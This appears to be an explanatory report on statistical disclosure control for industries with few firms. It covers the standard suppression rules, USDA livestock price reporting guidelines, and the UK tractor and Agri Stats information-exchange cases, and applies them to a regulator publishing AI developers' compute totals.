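# Re-identifying individual firms from aggregate figures when an industry has only a few members

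## How statistical agencies decide whether a total is safe to publish

Statistical agencies collect figures from firms in confidence and publish totals, such as an industry's sales or payroll. They promise each firm that nobody can work out its figures from these totals. Statisticians call the methods for keeping this promise statistical disclosure control. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for national statistical offices, gives two reasons for using them. The law in many countries requires agencies to protect firms' figures, and a firm that believes a competitor has worked out its turnover may refuse to answer the next survey or answer it wrongly.

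The promise of confidentiality is easy to keep in an industry of thousands of firms. Suppose, though, that a regulator asks five AI developers how much computing power each used last year and wants to publish only the total. This total is an aggregate, and the five firms are its contributors. Each firm already knows its own figure and who the other four are, and a foreign government may have stolen some of the figures. The regulator has to decide how much the total would add to what these readers know, and whether that is too much.

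Agencies use a few arithmetic tests to decide whether a total is safe to publish. The common ones were in use by 1978, according to *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's working paper *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005).

### Totals, counts and ratios

Most of the theory concerns magnitude data, in which each contributor reports a quantity, such as turnover, tonnes or hours of computing, and the agency adds them up. Firms differ enormously in size, so one or two may account for nearly all of a total, which is then close to the figure for those firms alone.

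A count gives the number of firms in some category, such as how many of the five developers had a security breach. Agencies worry less about counts because each firm adds at most one, whatever its size. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a chapter on fourteen federal agencies, reports that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis did not test its counts of companies at all. But a count can still disclose something. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, a guide for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, gives the hypothetical example of two uranium miners, each unaware of the other. Each learns that it has a competitor from a table showing two uranium firms.

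The number of AI incidents in a year mostly behaves like a magnitude rather than a simple count. The regulator adds up the different numbers of incidents that developers report, so a single developer can dominate the total.

Ratios are a third kind of figure. One example is an AI developer's speedup, which is how many times faster its research goes with AI assistance than without. Adding speedups into an industry total makes no sense, and a plain average counts small and large developers equally, so the tests for magnitude data need changes before they can be used here.

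### Who is reading

Agencies choose a test by assuming a particular reader and what that reader already knows. Outside information is anything the reader knows apart from the aggregate, whether from company statements, public estimates or leaks.

An outsider who contributed nothing to a total can still estimate one firm's figure from the total and some general knowledge. Hundepool and colleagues describe a region with 51 mining companies, one of which brings in 99 percent of the turnover. A mining company in the next region may not be able to name all 51, but it surely knows which one is big, and it can use the published total as a good approximation of that company's turnover.

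A firm that contributed to a total can learn more from it than an outsider can, because it can subtract its own figure. If a region has only two mining companies, each can calculate the other's turnover exactly.

Statistical agencies plan for readers who already know the figures of several contributors to a total. In an example from Hundepool and colleagues, four companies make up a total and one financial adviser works for three of them. The adviser can subtract the three known figures from the total to find the fourth. Readers who pool their figures, called a coalition, can do the same calculation, and so can a state intelligence service that holds leaked or stolen figures from several contributors.

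All of these readers are trying to re-identify a firm's data, which means learning its confidential figure exactly or within a useful margin. Attribution is the separate step of matching an unnamed figure or event to a named firm. Hundepool and colleagues draw a similar line between attribute disclosure, in which a reader ties a value or an estimate to a firm, and identity disclosure, in which a reader ties a firm's identity to a published record. For a total, attribution is usually trivial, since everybody in the business knows which firm is largest and lacks only its figure. But the median of five developers' figures is the exact figure of one of them, so a regulator that publishes the median reveals that figure, and a rival has only to work out whose it is. An incident summary that leaves out the developer's name poses the same problem, because it reveals the event and a rival may work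 out which developer was involved.

### The four rules

Write the contributions in order of size, $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge \dots \ge x_N$, and their total as $T$. An agency that uses one of the following rules withholds the total, which is called suppression, under these conditions:

- Minimum-count rule: the number of contributors $N$ is below a set minimum, often three.
- Dominance rule, or $(n,k)$ rule: the $n$ largest contributors make up more than $k$ percent of the total, $x_1 + \dots + x_n > \frac{k}{100}T$.
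- p-percent rule: $T - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}x_1$.
- pq rule: $\frac{q}{100}(T - x_1 - x_2) < \frac{p}{100}x_1$, where $q$ stands for how well readers could estimate the smaller firms' figures beforehand.

The minimum of three contributors prevents a firm from working out another's figure by subtracting its own from the total. If only one firm contributes, the total is that firm's figure. If two contribute, each can calculate the other's, but with three, subtraction leaves only the sum of the other two. The US Economic Research Service, which publishes farm and food statistics, required at least three observations. The National Center for Health Statistics required five cases, and Linehan and Dineen say five is often cited for business statistics.

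If an agency expects three contributors to pool their figures, it needs a minimum of five contributors so that the pool still faces two unknowns. Hundepool and colleagues doubt that a minimum above three normally makes sense, since an agency cannot tell how large a pool to expect. They imagine a total with 100 contributors, 99 of which are listed companies that publish their figures. Anyone could subtract those figures to find the remaining one, so a minimum that prevented this would have to block every total with fewer than 101 contributors. The objection is weaker for five AI developers, because a regulator can check what each firm has already made public.

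A minimum count ignores the size of respondents, which the dominance rule takes into account. The Economic Research Service required both at least three observations and that each respondent represent less than 60 percent of the published total, unless a respondent above that limit gave written permission. The second requirement is a dominance rule with $n = 1$ and $k = 60$, and one of the few cases in which an agency has disclosed its actual threshold.

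A limit on the largest firm's share can protect its figure from outsiders but not from other firms in the total. Hundepool and colleagues give the example of a total of 100,000 in which the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The largest firm's 50 percent share is below both a 90 percent limit and the Economic Research Service's 60 percent limit. But the second-largest firm can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that its rival contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2 percent too high.

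### Why the p-percent rule looks at the second-largest firm

The p-percent rule starts from exactly that subtraction. The second-largest firm knows $T$ and $x_2$. When it takes one from the other, it has $T - x_2$, which consists of the largest firm's figure plus everything that the smaller firms contributed. As an estimate of $x_1$ this is too high by

$$(T - x_2) - x_1 = T - x_1 - x_2.$$

The second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's figure by subtracting its own from the published total. This estimate is too high by the combined contribution of all the smaller firms, so if they contribute almost nothing, it is nearly exact.

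An error of 8 units is large when estimating a figure of 10 but small when estimating a figure of 1,000. The agency therefore compares the error with $x_1$, the largest firm's figure, and withholds the total if the error is less than $p$ percent of $x_1$. The agency thus promises the largest firm that a rival cannot use the published total and its own figure to estimate $x_1$ to within $p$ percent.

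The agency only needs to check the two largest firms, not every pair. When firm $j$ estimates firm $i$, its relative error is $(T - x_i - x_j)/x_i$. This is smallest when $i$ is the largest firm and $j$ the second largest, because that pair gives the smallest numerator and the largest denominator. Hundepool and de Wolf (2011), in *Statistical disclosure control*, a methods paper from Statistics Netherlands, state that if the second-largest contributor cannot estimate the largest to within $p$ percent, then no contributor can estimate any other that closely. The rule also includes the minimum count of three, because with one or two contributors $T - x_1 - x_2$ is zero and the total fails whatever $p$ is.

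Like the $p$-percent rule, the dominance rule with $n = 2$ takes the second-largest firm into account, and agencies can convert between the two rules by setting $p = 100(100-k)/k$. Linehan and Dineen give the example of a €100,000 total in which two companies have €50,000 and €41,000. Together they hold 91 percent, which is above the limit of 80, so the total fails the $(2,80)$ rule. The corresponding $p$ is 25, and the total also fails the $p$-percent rule because the remaining €9,000 is less than 25 percent of €50,000.

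The p-percent rule and the dominance rule do not always agree. Hundepool and colleagues give an example of a total of 110,000 with leading contributions of 52,000 and 50,000. The second firm can estimate the largest firm's contribution at 60,000, which is 15.4 percent too high, so the total passes the p-percent rule at $p = 10$. Under the matching dominance rule, with $k = 90.9$, the agency would withhold it. They recommend the p-percent rule because it measures the error against the contribution that needs protecting, while the dominance rule measures it against the total and withholds more than it has to.

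In deriving the p-percent rule, the committee assumes that before publication any contributor can estimate another's figure to within 100 percent, meaning it knows only that the figure lies between zero and twice its true value. The pq rule lets the agency assume that contributors know more, by replacing 100 with a smaller number $q$. If the second-largest firm can estimate the smaller firms' combined figure to within $q$ percent, it can subtract that estimate and its own figure from the total $T$. Its estimate of the largest firm's figure is then off by at most $q$ percent of $T - x_1 - x_2$. With $q = 100$ the pq rule is the same as the p-percent rule. The lower $q$ is, the more totals the agency has to withhold.

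### The numbers agencies choose

Many agencies name the rule they use but keep its parameter secret. According to the committee's 2005 survey, the Census Bureau used the p-percent rule for its economic census without publishing $p$. The Energy Information Administration used the pq rule and kept the parameter confidential, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics was replacing its dominance rules with the p-percent rule, also with a secret value. The survey is now dated, and the committee has since turned the report into a Data Protection Toolkit. Hundepool and colleagues also call it absolutely essential to keep the parameters of concentration rules confidential. Statistics Netherlands discloses only that $p$ lies between 5 and 15. Each statistical division picks its own value in that range, and nobody may reveal it to outsiders.

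### Two invented industries, and a third

All figures in this part are invented. Suppose an agency requires at least three contributors, allows no firm to contribute 60 percent or more of the total, and applies the p-percent rule at $p = 15$, the strict end of the Dutch range. Every total is 100, so each contribution is also a percentage share.

| Invented contributions | Number of firms | Largest share (must be below 60) | Second firm's error, $T - x_1 - x_2$ | 15 percent of $x_1$ | Outcome |
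|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 25, 20, 10, 5 | 5 | 40 | 35 | 6 | publish |
| 62, 30, 8 | 3 | 62 | 8 | 9.3 | withhold |
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 5 | publish |

In the five-firm industry, the firm with 25 subtracts its own figure from the total and gets 75 as its estimate for a rival that has 40. The estimate is nearly double the true figure, so the total passes by a wide margin.

The margin of safety shrinks quickly if readers know more. If a state intelligence service holds the figures of the firms with 25, 20 and 10, it can subtract them from the total of 100 and estimate the largest firm at 45. The true figure is 40, so the error is only 5, which is under the limit of 6. With leaks from only the firms with 25 and 20, the error would be 15, well above the limit. The total can also fail without any leaks. If the firm with 25 can estimate the combined figure of its three smaller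 rivals to within 17 percent, its error is at most 17 percent of 35, or 5.95, and the total fails a pq test with $p = 15$ and $q = 17$. The same five-firm total can therefore be very safe or unsafe, depending on a judgement about outside information that no formula supplies. In the AI industry, published estimates of individual developers' computing power would lower $q$ in this way.

The industry with shares of 62, 30 and 8 percent passes only the minimum count. Its largest firm is over the 60 percent limit. The second-largest firm can subtract its own share from the total and estimate its rival's at 70 percent, which is 8 points, or 13 percent, too high. That error is below the 9.3 points required at $p = 15$ but above the 6.2 required at $p = 10$, so two Dutch divisions, both within their official range, could reach opposite decisions under the p-percent rule.

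Agencies guard the value of $p$ because a firm that knows it can estimate a rival's figure more closely. Suppose an industry's total $T$ is 100, of which the largest firm contributes $x_1 = 62$ and the second largest contributes $x_2 = 30$. The second firm can subtract its own figure from the total and conclude that its rival's is at most 70. If the agency uses only the p-percent rule and sets $p$ at 10, it publishes the total only when $T - x_1 - x_2$ is at least a tenth of $x_1$. If the second firm knows this, it can divide 70 by 1.1 and lower its upper bound to 63.6, which is less than 3 percent above the true figure.

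The three equal firms pass everything in the table, and they would pass the p-percent rule at any $p$ up to 100. Yet each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the exact sum of the other two, 66.7. The four rules were designed to protect one firm's figure at a time, but the combined strength of its two rivals may be most of what a firm wants to know. If one of the three already knows a second firm's figure to within 10 percent, it can also calculate the third's to within 10 percent. If two of them pool their figures, or a state service obtains both through leaks, they can calculate the third exactly.

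### What the rules take for granted

The tests assume that the published number is a simple sum of non-negative contributions. *Technical Notes*, an appendix to the committee's report, lists ways to extend them to other figures. For a weighted average, such as a price weighted by volume, the agency tests the weights. For a difference that is generally positive, such as gross production minus inputs, it tests gross production. A plain average needs no special treatment, but it gives no more protection than the total, because anyone who knows that there are five contributors can multiply the average by five to get the total.

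The rules for judging whether a total is safe depend on the agency counting firms correctly. A company that reports through several branches can show up as several contributors, and Hundepool and colleagues warn that what look like the three largest contributors may all belong to one company. The agency has to merge such entries before it applies any rule. Otherwise, a total can look safe because the largest firm's own subsidiaries are counted as small competitors.

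The usual p-percent rule assumes that firms have little outside information about each other, which is probably its hardest assumption to defend when a handful of firms watch each other closely. Agencies can lower $q$ or plan for larger coalitions, as in the examples above, but they have to guess the right values.

Agencies apply each test to one total at a time, so readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure from the published ones. Hundepool and colleagues give the example of a sector that produces 56,600 million euros and has three subsectors. The agency withholds one sensitive subsector and publishes the other two, at 47,600 and 8,002, so any reader can subtract and find 998. Agencies respond with complementary suppression, withholding a further figure so that the subtraction no longer works. Readers can also subtract figures from different periods. If either of two figures was withheld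 when it first came out, the committee advises, the agency must also withhold the change between them. If a regulator publishes a total for five developers this year and for four of them next year, readers can subtract one from the other, even though both totals may have passed every test when they were published.

When an industry has few firms, applying the disclosure rules strictly may leave an agency with very little to publish. In European foreign trade statistics, agencies protect only enterprises that have asked for protection, because the ordinary tests would suppress a very large part of the tables. The Energy Information Administration applied no disclosure rules at all to some of its energy supply data, which come from a small number of companies, a few of them very large. It first announced the proposal and invited public comment. When it then asked the companies for their data,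 it told them that a knowledgeable person might be able to estimate what a specific respondent had reported.

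## US meat price reports: loosening the rule so that reports could appear

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had the same problem as the Energy Information Administration when it began collecting prices from large meatpackers in 2001. It applied a standard disclosure test to every figure, and nearly a third of its daily cattle and hog reports were never published. USDA then loosened the test. Whether an AI regulator could do the same depends on why the looser test was tolerable for meatpackers.

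### Why packers must report their prices

Meatpackers buy live animals from farmers and feedlots, slaughter them and sell the meat. Until 2001 they reported their prices to USDA voluntarily. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act*, a 2019 overview for Congress, voluntary reporting stopped working in the 1990s. A few packers came to handle more of the trade, and they bought fewer animals at prices negotiated on the spot and more under formulas and contracts whose terms outsiders never saw. USDA estimated in 2000 that the voluntary reports missed 35 to 40 percent of transactions for cattle, 75 percent for hogs and 40 percent for lambs. Some farmers said they could no longer tell what a fair price was.

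Congress responded with the Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act of 1999. Opponents, including some packers, had argued that the law could expose confidential company information. Other packers supported a national law, partly because states had started to write their own price-reporting laws.

The act's confidentiality section, which OpenJurist's *7 USC 1636* reproduces, protects the identity of the people and firms involved and their proprietary business information. Officials may not reveal anything about a packer's business without its consent, with exceptions for official duties, enforcement and the courts. The Secretary of Agriculture must also publish the data following "aggregation guidelines", which Congress left the Secretary to write.

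### The first rule: 3/60

Packers began reporting on 2 April 2001. They sent in data two or three times a day, and USDA published its reports an hour after receiving it. USDA's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting* (2001), a notice in the Federal Register, gives the two conditions of the first guideline, known as 3/60:

- At least three firms had to contribute to each category of data in each reporting period.
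- No firm could account for 60 percent or more of the volume in any category in that period.

This guideline combines a minimum-count rule with a dominance rule for the single largest firm, as the Economic Research Service did. USDA had not seen the data before and could not predict how many packers would be buying at any hour, so it applied the guideline cautiously, to every cell of every report. An annual survey might pass this test easily, but these reports had to pass it for a few hours' purchases of one kind of animal, and often too few packers had bought any.

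Between 2 April and 14 June 2001, USDA withheld about 30 percent of its scheduled daily cattle and swine reports (703 of 2,376). It released many others with lines or whole sections missing. The Congressional Research Service gives lower shares, 24 percent of daily reports and 20 percent of weekly ones, for a period one day longer. USDA's count covers only cattle and swine, which may explain part of the difference. By either count, farmers were missing much of the market information the law was meant to give them.

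A reader who knew the guideline could also conclude from a missing report that fewer than three packers had contributed or that one of them had at least 60 percent of the volume.

### The replacement: 3/70/20

On 20 August 2001, USDA replaced 3/60 with a guideline that looks at a report's recent history and not at each issue separately. USDA's *Confidentiality Guidelines for the Livestock Mandatory Reporting Program*, a one-page statement of the rule, lists three conditions, all measured over the most recent 60 days:

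- At least three firms provide data at least 50 percent of the time.
- No firm provides more than 70 percent of the data for a report.
- No firm is the only contributor to an individual report more than 20 percent of the time.

The 60 days are weekdays, so the window lasts about twelve weeks. If a report appears once each weekday, one packer could be the only source for 12 of the 60 issues, and another packer could be the only source for 12 more.

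USDA estimated that the new guideline would have withheld fewer than 2 percent of the reports from the spring of 2001, or fewer than 48, compared with 703 under the old one. The trial period contained only 54 weekdays, so none of those reports was preceded by a full 60-day window. The estimate measures only how many reports could appear, and USDA did not publish a test of whether packers could identify one another in them.

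An invented log of ten issues of one report shows how the two guidelines differ. Packers A, B and C are the only buyers, and the numbers are head of cattle.

| Invented issues | A | B | C | Under 3/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 (each) | 50 | 30 | 20 | publish |
| 7 | 50 | none | none | withhold |
| 8 | none | 30 | none | withhold |
| 9 | none | none | 20 | withhold |
| 10 | 50 | 30 | none | withhold |

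Under 3/60, USDA would withhold the last four issues. Under 3/70/20, it would publish all ten. All three packers contribute to six issues, and each contributes to at least seven, so the log meets the first condition on either reading of its loose wording. Packer A bought 400 of the 780 cattle, or 51 percent, which is below the 70 percent limit. No packer was alone in more than one issue, which is within the 20 percent limit.

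Issues 7, 8 and 9 each contain the exact price that one packer paid. USDA accepted this because it withholds the number and identity of the contributors to every report, so a reader could not tell that the price came from one packer, or from which one. It had also found that, for most reports, the pattern of firms submitting data was random, even when fewer than three contributed, and that no single firm provided most of the data.

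Issue 10 shows what a rival can still calculate. Suppose it gives an average price $P$ for $V$ head, and B knows that it bought $v_B$ of them at an average of $p_B$. Treating all the animals as the same weight, B can work out the average price that everyone else paid:

$$p_{\text{others}} = \frac{PV - p_B v_B}{V - v_B}.$$

If the published figures are 80 head at an average of \$200 and B bought 30 of them at \$206, the other 50 cost an average of \$196.40, which is A's price. But B can't be sure that A was the only other buyer, so it doesn't know whether \$196.40 is one rival's price or the average of two rivals' prices.

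However, B might guess from the volume, because A always buys 50 head in this example and B would soon recognise the number. Real purchases vary from day to day, which weakens the clue but doesn't remove it. A feedlot that sold to A that morning would know even more. The 3/70/20 guideline doesn't account for such outside information, so its protection depends on buying patterns staying irregular. In case those patterns changed, USDA ordered a daily computer log of how each report measured up against the guideline, and said staff would review it for trends in who was contributing.

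### The same rule with five AI developers

Suppose five AI developers report their computing power to a regulator every quarter and the regulator publishes the total. A window of 60 reports spans twelve weeks for a daily cattle report, but it would span 15 years for this quarterly total and 60 years for an annual one.

Even if the regulator shortened the window to four quarters, the same five firms would contribute every quarter, and none would be the only contributor. The first and third conditions would therefore always hold, whatever the firms' sizes. Only the 70 percent limit could stop a total from appearing, and it is looser than the 60 percent limit it replaced.

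The regulator would thus have USDA's looser rule without the irregular participation that compensated for it. The three-firm industry from the previous section, with invented shares of 62, 30 and 8 percent, fails 3/60 but passes 3/70/20, and its second-largest firm can still estimate the largest firm's figure to within 13 percent. With invented shares of 70, 25 and 5 percent, the total would also pass 3/70/20, and the second firm's estimate would be 75, only 7 percent too high.

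Keeping the contributors secret would not help much either with a fixed group of developers, because anyone who knows which developers must report knows whose figures are in the total. Secrecy is useful in USDA's reports because a reader who knows every packer in the region still doesn't know which of them bought cattle that morning.

A regulator might try to create some doubt by leaving one randomly chosen developer out of each quarter's total. If five developers had figures of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5, the published total would be 60 without the largest and 95 without the smallest. A reader who roughly knew the firms' sizes could tell which firm was missing each quarter and compare the totals to estimate the firms' figures. The published number would also no longer be the industry total the regulator set out to provide.

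A packer that correctly attributes one cattle price learns only what a rival paid during a few hours of one day, and has to guess again for the next report, while a developer that works out a rival's annual computing power has the figure for the whole year. USDA's *3/70/20 Confidentiality Guideline*, a slide presentation about the change, lists the criteria that the livestock program was meeting when USDA relaxed its rule. The first is a large census with many companies, which isn't possible in an industry of five developers.

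Incident reports are closer to the cattle case, because different developers may have something to report each quarter. But if incidents are rare, a regulator would not have a long series of reports to obscure any one developer's identity, and a single news story could reveal who was involved.

### When the contributors disappear

The new guideline allowed for packers that stayed out of the market on some days, but it did not help when a market had too few packers left. USDA usually merges a thin category with a larger one. The slides mention grouping areas into regions, publishing national figures, using rolling averages and combining types of purchase. For example, USDA created a category in 2008 for cattle to be delivered in 15 to 30 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the confidentiality guideline kept USDA from publishing those prices separately, so it reported a single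 category of 0 to 30 days. It began publishing the two periods separately in November 2017, after a study.

Lamb had fewer buyers whose figures could be combined. In 2016 packers bought about 60 percent of lambs under formulas and 40 percent through negotiation. Throughout 2017 USDA could not publish data on formula purchases because too few companies bought enough lambs that way, and in December it dropped the weekly report that covered both kinds of purchase. At the industry's request, USDA commissioned a study of whether it could relax the guideline for lamb. The study found that it could not, and suggested a comprehensive report combining formula and negotiated purchases, which USDA adopted.

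USDA published a combined price beside the negotiated one, but not the number of lambs bought under formulas. A reader would need the number bought each way to recover the formula price by differencing the two averages.

Even the combined report did not last. In 2020 the lamb trade lost the Mountain States Rosen plant in Greeley, Colorado. Because of the confidentiality guidelines, producers then lost access to the negotiated, formula and comprehensive prices for slaughter lambs, according to Western Ag Network's *USDA Needs Lamb Sales Reports* (2020). The American Sheep Industry Association asked producers and feeders to voluntarily report their direct sales of feeder lambs (lambs sold for fattening) to USDA. These sales could give the trade some idea of the market but could not replace the missing slaughter prices.

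USDA stopped publishing another lamb report altogether as of 24 March 2025, explaining that there were too few participants to protect confidentiality. The report, which went back to 1993, counted the lambs on the first of each month in Colorado feedlots with room for at least 5,000 head. It resembles an AI computing total more closely than the daily cattle reports do, because it was a count rather than a price and covered a few large feedlots that were fixed in place. A reader could expect much the same feedlots to be in the total each month.

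### Did Congress renew the law?

Congress extended the reporting law for ten weeks but, as of late November 2026, had not renewed it for longer. The law was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, after four successive one-year extensions (PolicyRisk, *§1636i Termination of Authority*, 2026). Section 119 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap spending bill, moved the date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The President signed the bill on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

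A longer renewal may come through the farm bill, the package of agricultural laws that Congress revises every few years. The House passed its version on 30 April 2026, and a Senate committee reported a different one on 16 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill*. PolicyRisk's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act* (2026), a secondary summary, says the House bill includes language to renew livestock reporting. On 30 November, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another stopgap seemed inevitable, but lawmakers had not agreed on one.

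If the law lapsed again, the reports would not necessarily end at once. When it lapsed in September 2005, Congress took a year to restore it. USDA asked packers to keep reporting voluntarily, and about 90 percent did, which was enough for USDA to publish most reports. In a category with only three packers, though, a single refusal could stop publication.

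## When the readers are rivals: UK tractors and Agri Stats

USDA collects packers' prices because a law requires it, and anyone may read the reports. Firms in some industries set up their own exchange instead, sending figures to a trade association or private company that combines them and returns the results to the same firms. Every reader is a competitor that knows its own figure and has a commercial reason to work out the others. Competition authorities have acted against two such exchanges, one for farm tractors in the United Kingdom and one for meat in the United States. Their concern is what firms will do with whatever they learn, whereas a statistical agency worries that a reader might learn one firm's figure.

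### The UK tractor exchange

British buyers took about 20,000 new tractors a year, mostly from Ford, Case, Massey-Ferguson and John Deere. According to the European Commission's competition decision *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992), these four held 76 to 77 percent of sales, and about 80 percent after Fiat took over Ford's tractor business. Each had between 15 and 25 percent, while Renault, Deutz and Same-Lamborghini had only 2 or 3 percent each. These seven suppliers and Fiat were the eight members of the exchange, and together they held 87 to 88 percent of the market.

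The exchange had run since at least November 1975. When a buyer registered a tractor for road use, the government received a form with its make, model, serial number, dealer and the buyer's postcode. The Department of Transport passed these forms to a computer bureau working for the manufacturers' trade association, and the bureau turned them into reports for the members. They contained:

- industry totals, which members could break down by horsepower, by area as small as a postcode sector, and by period as short as a week;
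- each member's exact sales and market share, by model and by postcode sector, with daily figures for the country as a whole;
- the sales of each member's own dealers, including sales outside a dealer's home territory.

The reports named the member firms, so members had no need to re-identify one another. Under a 1979 policy outline, members were not to learn an outside firm's sales by make or model "either directly or by deduction". The bureau combined the sales of all non-members into a single figure called "others".

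Until September 1988, the bureau also sent manufacturers the registration forms for tractors that independent importers had brought in. The serial number let a manufacturer trace an imported tractor to the foreign dealer that had sold it. Some manufacturers used the forms to stop such imports, which competed with their own British dealers.

### The ten-tractor minimum

The European Commission objected to industry totals only when they covered fewer than ten tractors, because a member could compare such a total with its own sales and work out a rival's. In an invented example, a report shows that six tractors of one horsepower class were sold in one dealer's territory in May. A manufacturer whose dealer sold four can tell that its rivals sold the other two, and the dealer probably knows which rival was selling there. The Commission accepted totals even for a single postcode sector if every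 report contained at least ten tractors.

The minimum of ten applies to the number of tractors sold, but the danger comes from having too few sellers. If two firms sold seven and five tractors in an area, the total of twelve would pass, and each firm could calculate the other's sales exactly. The Commission had found that only two or three suppliers competed in some territories and horsepower classes. The minimum makes exact deduction less common because larger totals tend to include more sellers.

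### Why the Commission condemned the exchange

A supplier could already learn its rivals' prices from their price lists and by telephoning dealers to find out their usual discounts, but it could not easily learn how many tractors its rivals sold. A firm that quietly offered a better deal could therefore gain customers before its rivals noticed. The European Commission called this "hidden competition" and considered it the main competition left in a market with so few sellers.

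The exchange made it hard to cut prices secretly. If John Deere cut prices on one model in one county, its rivals could see its sales rise and match the offer for that model in that county only. Without the reports, they would have had to guess where and how hard to respond, and might have offered discounts on more models in more places. A supplier that expects an immediate and precise response has little to gain from cutting its price.

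Newcomers were at a disadvantage whether or not they joined the exchange. Those that stayed out lacked information their competitors had, and those that joined had to show the four leaders exactly where they were winning customers.

The members argued that the figures came from government records and described only past sales. The Commission replied that the records were of little use to a single firm until the bureau had sorted them. It added that a public authority that supplies data on individual competitors may in some circumstances be open to a complaint itself. Past sales are a good guide to what a competitor will do next in a stable or shrinking market.

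However, the Commission was less strict about older figures. It accepted a yearly exchange of year-old figures that named each competitor and broke down its sales by model, as long as the areas were no smaller than regions or types of farmland. Three members said they could manage with an exchange that did not identify competitors' sales for periods shorter than a year.

The evidence of harm was the weakest part of the case. Members pointed out that market shares had changed while the exchange was running. The Commission answered that shares would have been different without it, but conceded that proving this was impossible in practice. It inferred the harm from the small number of sellers, the difficulty of entering the market and the detail of the data.

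John Deere challenged the decision, lost in 1994, and appealed. The European Court of Justice held in *John Deere Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1998) that the Commission did not need to show an actual effect on competition, because potential effects count. It also held that an information exchange can impair competition in a highly concentrated market when the information consists of business secrets that reveal competitors' sales, circulates regularly at short intervals, and goes to the main suppliers but not to other suppliers or consumers.

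### What meat processors sent to Agri Stats

Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, collected figures from competing meat processors and sent back detailed reports. Unlike the tractor bureau, it removed the firms' names from the figures. The US government sued it in September 2023, and six states joined the case that November. The Federal Register (2026) contains the complaint, a proposed settlement and the government's explanation of the terms. Agri Stats agreed to settle without admitting any of the complaint's allegations, and no trial took place.

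The complaint names 21 chicken processors, 8 pork processors and 15 turkey processors as participants. According to the government, the chicken processors held at least 90 percent of their market. Agri Stats downloaded data from processors' accounts, including the customer, price and quantity of every sale, wages, feed costs, bird weights and production line speeds. It checked the data for accuracy and converted them to common measures. A processor had to submit complete data for all its plants to receive the reports.

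The government alleges that the weekly sales reports covered the previous week and compared prices for narrowly defined products. One line, for marinated chicken drumsticks in large trays, showed the recipient that it had made about 19 percent of national sales and that its price ranked seventh among eight sellers. It also showed the average price, the average price in the top quartile (the highest-priced quarter), and how much revenue the recipient was giving up by charging less than either. Some lines covered only two sellers, so each could work out the other's average price.

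Other reports contained a row of figures for each plant, with a number in place of its name. One listed how many breeder chicks each plant's suppliers had received. Breeder hens start laying about six months after they arrive, so a rise in chick numbers is an early sign that a competitor plans to produce more chicken.

### How processors attributed unnamed figures

Although the rows in Agri Stats reports didn't name companies, the government alleges that many processors worked out which companies the rows described. Agri Stats put a list of participating companies and plants at the front of each report, so readers only had to match the names to the rows. At least one subscriber told Agri Stats that it would drop certain reports if the lists disappeared.

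Rankings provided further clues. A Butterball employee boasted of using a turkey profit report to "pick the companies for rankings with 100% certainty". Even a processor that cannot name the firms can use its own rank to narrow down their figures. Suppose three processors sell equal amounts of a product at an average of \$2.02 a pound. The one charging \$2.00 can calculate that its two rivals average \$2.03. If the report also ranks it second of three, one rival must charge less than \$2.00, so the other must charge more than \$2.06.

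People in the industry could also recognise plants from what they already knew, since an unusual product or way of operating might identify a plant's row. Once readers had identified a plant in one report, they could find it in others. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places, so readers could find a number from the profit report in the reports on farming, processing and sales. Two plants were unlikely to share a figure as precise as, for example, an invented cost of 31.4728 cents a pound.

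According to the complaint, companies did this routinely. Tyson held regular meetings, with staff from several departments, to identify pork plants. An employee of Mountaire, a chicken company, considered such work part of her official duties. In 2015 Cargill kept a spreadsheet with the turkey prices of Butterball, Jennie-O, Cooper Farms and Perdue. The government also alleges that Agri Stats knew what its customers were doing, took no action and sometimes revealed more itself. When Cargill asked about complaints that its ground turkey was expensive, an Agri Stats account manager told it how many cents higher or lower its price was than other suppliers' at particular supermarket chains.

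The complaint named between 8 and 21 participants in each of these markets, more than there are frontier AI developers. Processors also had more to work with than readers of a single total would, because a total has no rows to match or decimals to trace. But an AI developer that knows when a rival opened a data centre, or has hired some of its staff, has the same kind of outside information that let processors recognise each other's plants.

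### Raising prices without identifying anyone

Some of the alleged harm did not depend on re-identifying firms. In January 2010, the government alleges, Tyson set out to raise its prices for packaged fresh chicken to the national average in Agri Stats' reports. To do this, it needed to know only that average and its own price. By May 2012 it had raised its average price for these products by over 20 percent. Another report gave the total weight of chicken in processors' freezers. After that report showed six weeks of falling stocks in 2011, Mountaire's chief executive told staff to make the salespeople raise prices.

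The government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats showed as low as to cut one it showed as high. He would have expected the two rates to be about equal if the reports had no effect on competition. Agri Stats paused its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits. After allowing for other causes, Rysman found that pork prices then fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent.

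This is more evidence of harm than the European Commission had for tractors, but it comes from one side's expert and nobody tested it at trial. The figures are also the highest in his range. The pandemic disrupted meat markets soon after the pause, so the result depends heavily on how well he separated the pandemic's effects from those of the pause.

### The settlement

The Justice Department announced the proposed settlement on 7 May 2026. It would require Agri Stats to stop its sales reports and limit its cost and production reports to more general ones. Each of the main restrictions makes a particular kind of inference harder.

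| Restriction on Agri Stats | What readers could no longer do |
|---|---|
| No sales reports or price comparisons | See how far their prices are below rivals' |
| No participant lists | Match a list of names to unnamed rows |
| No rankings | Use their own position to narrow down rivals' figures |
| No "flags", which show how many firms or plants are behind a figure | Spot an average that includes only one rival |
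| No rows for a single firm or plant, with limited exceptions | Follow one plant from report to report |
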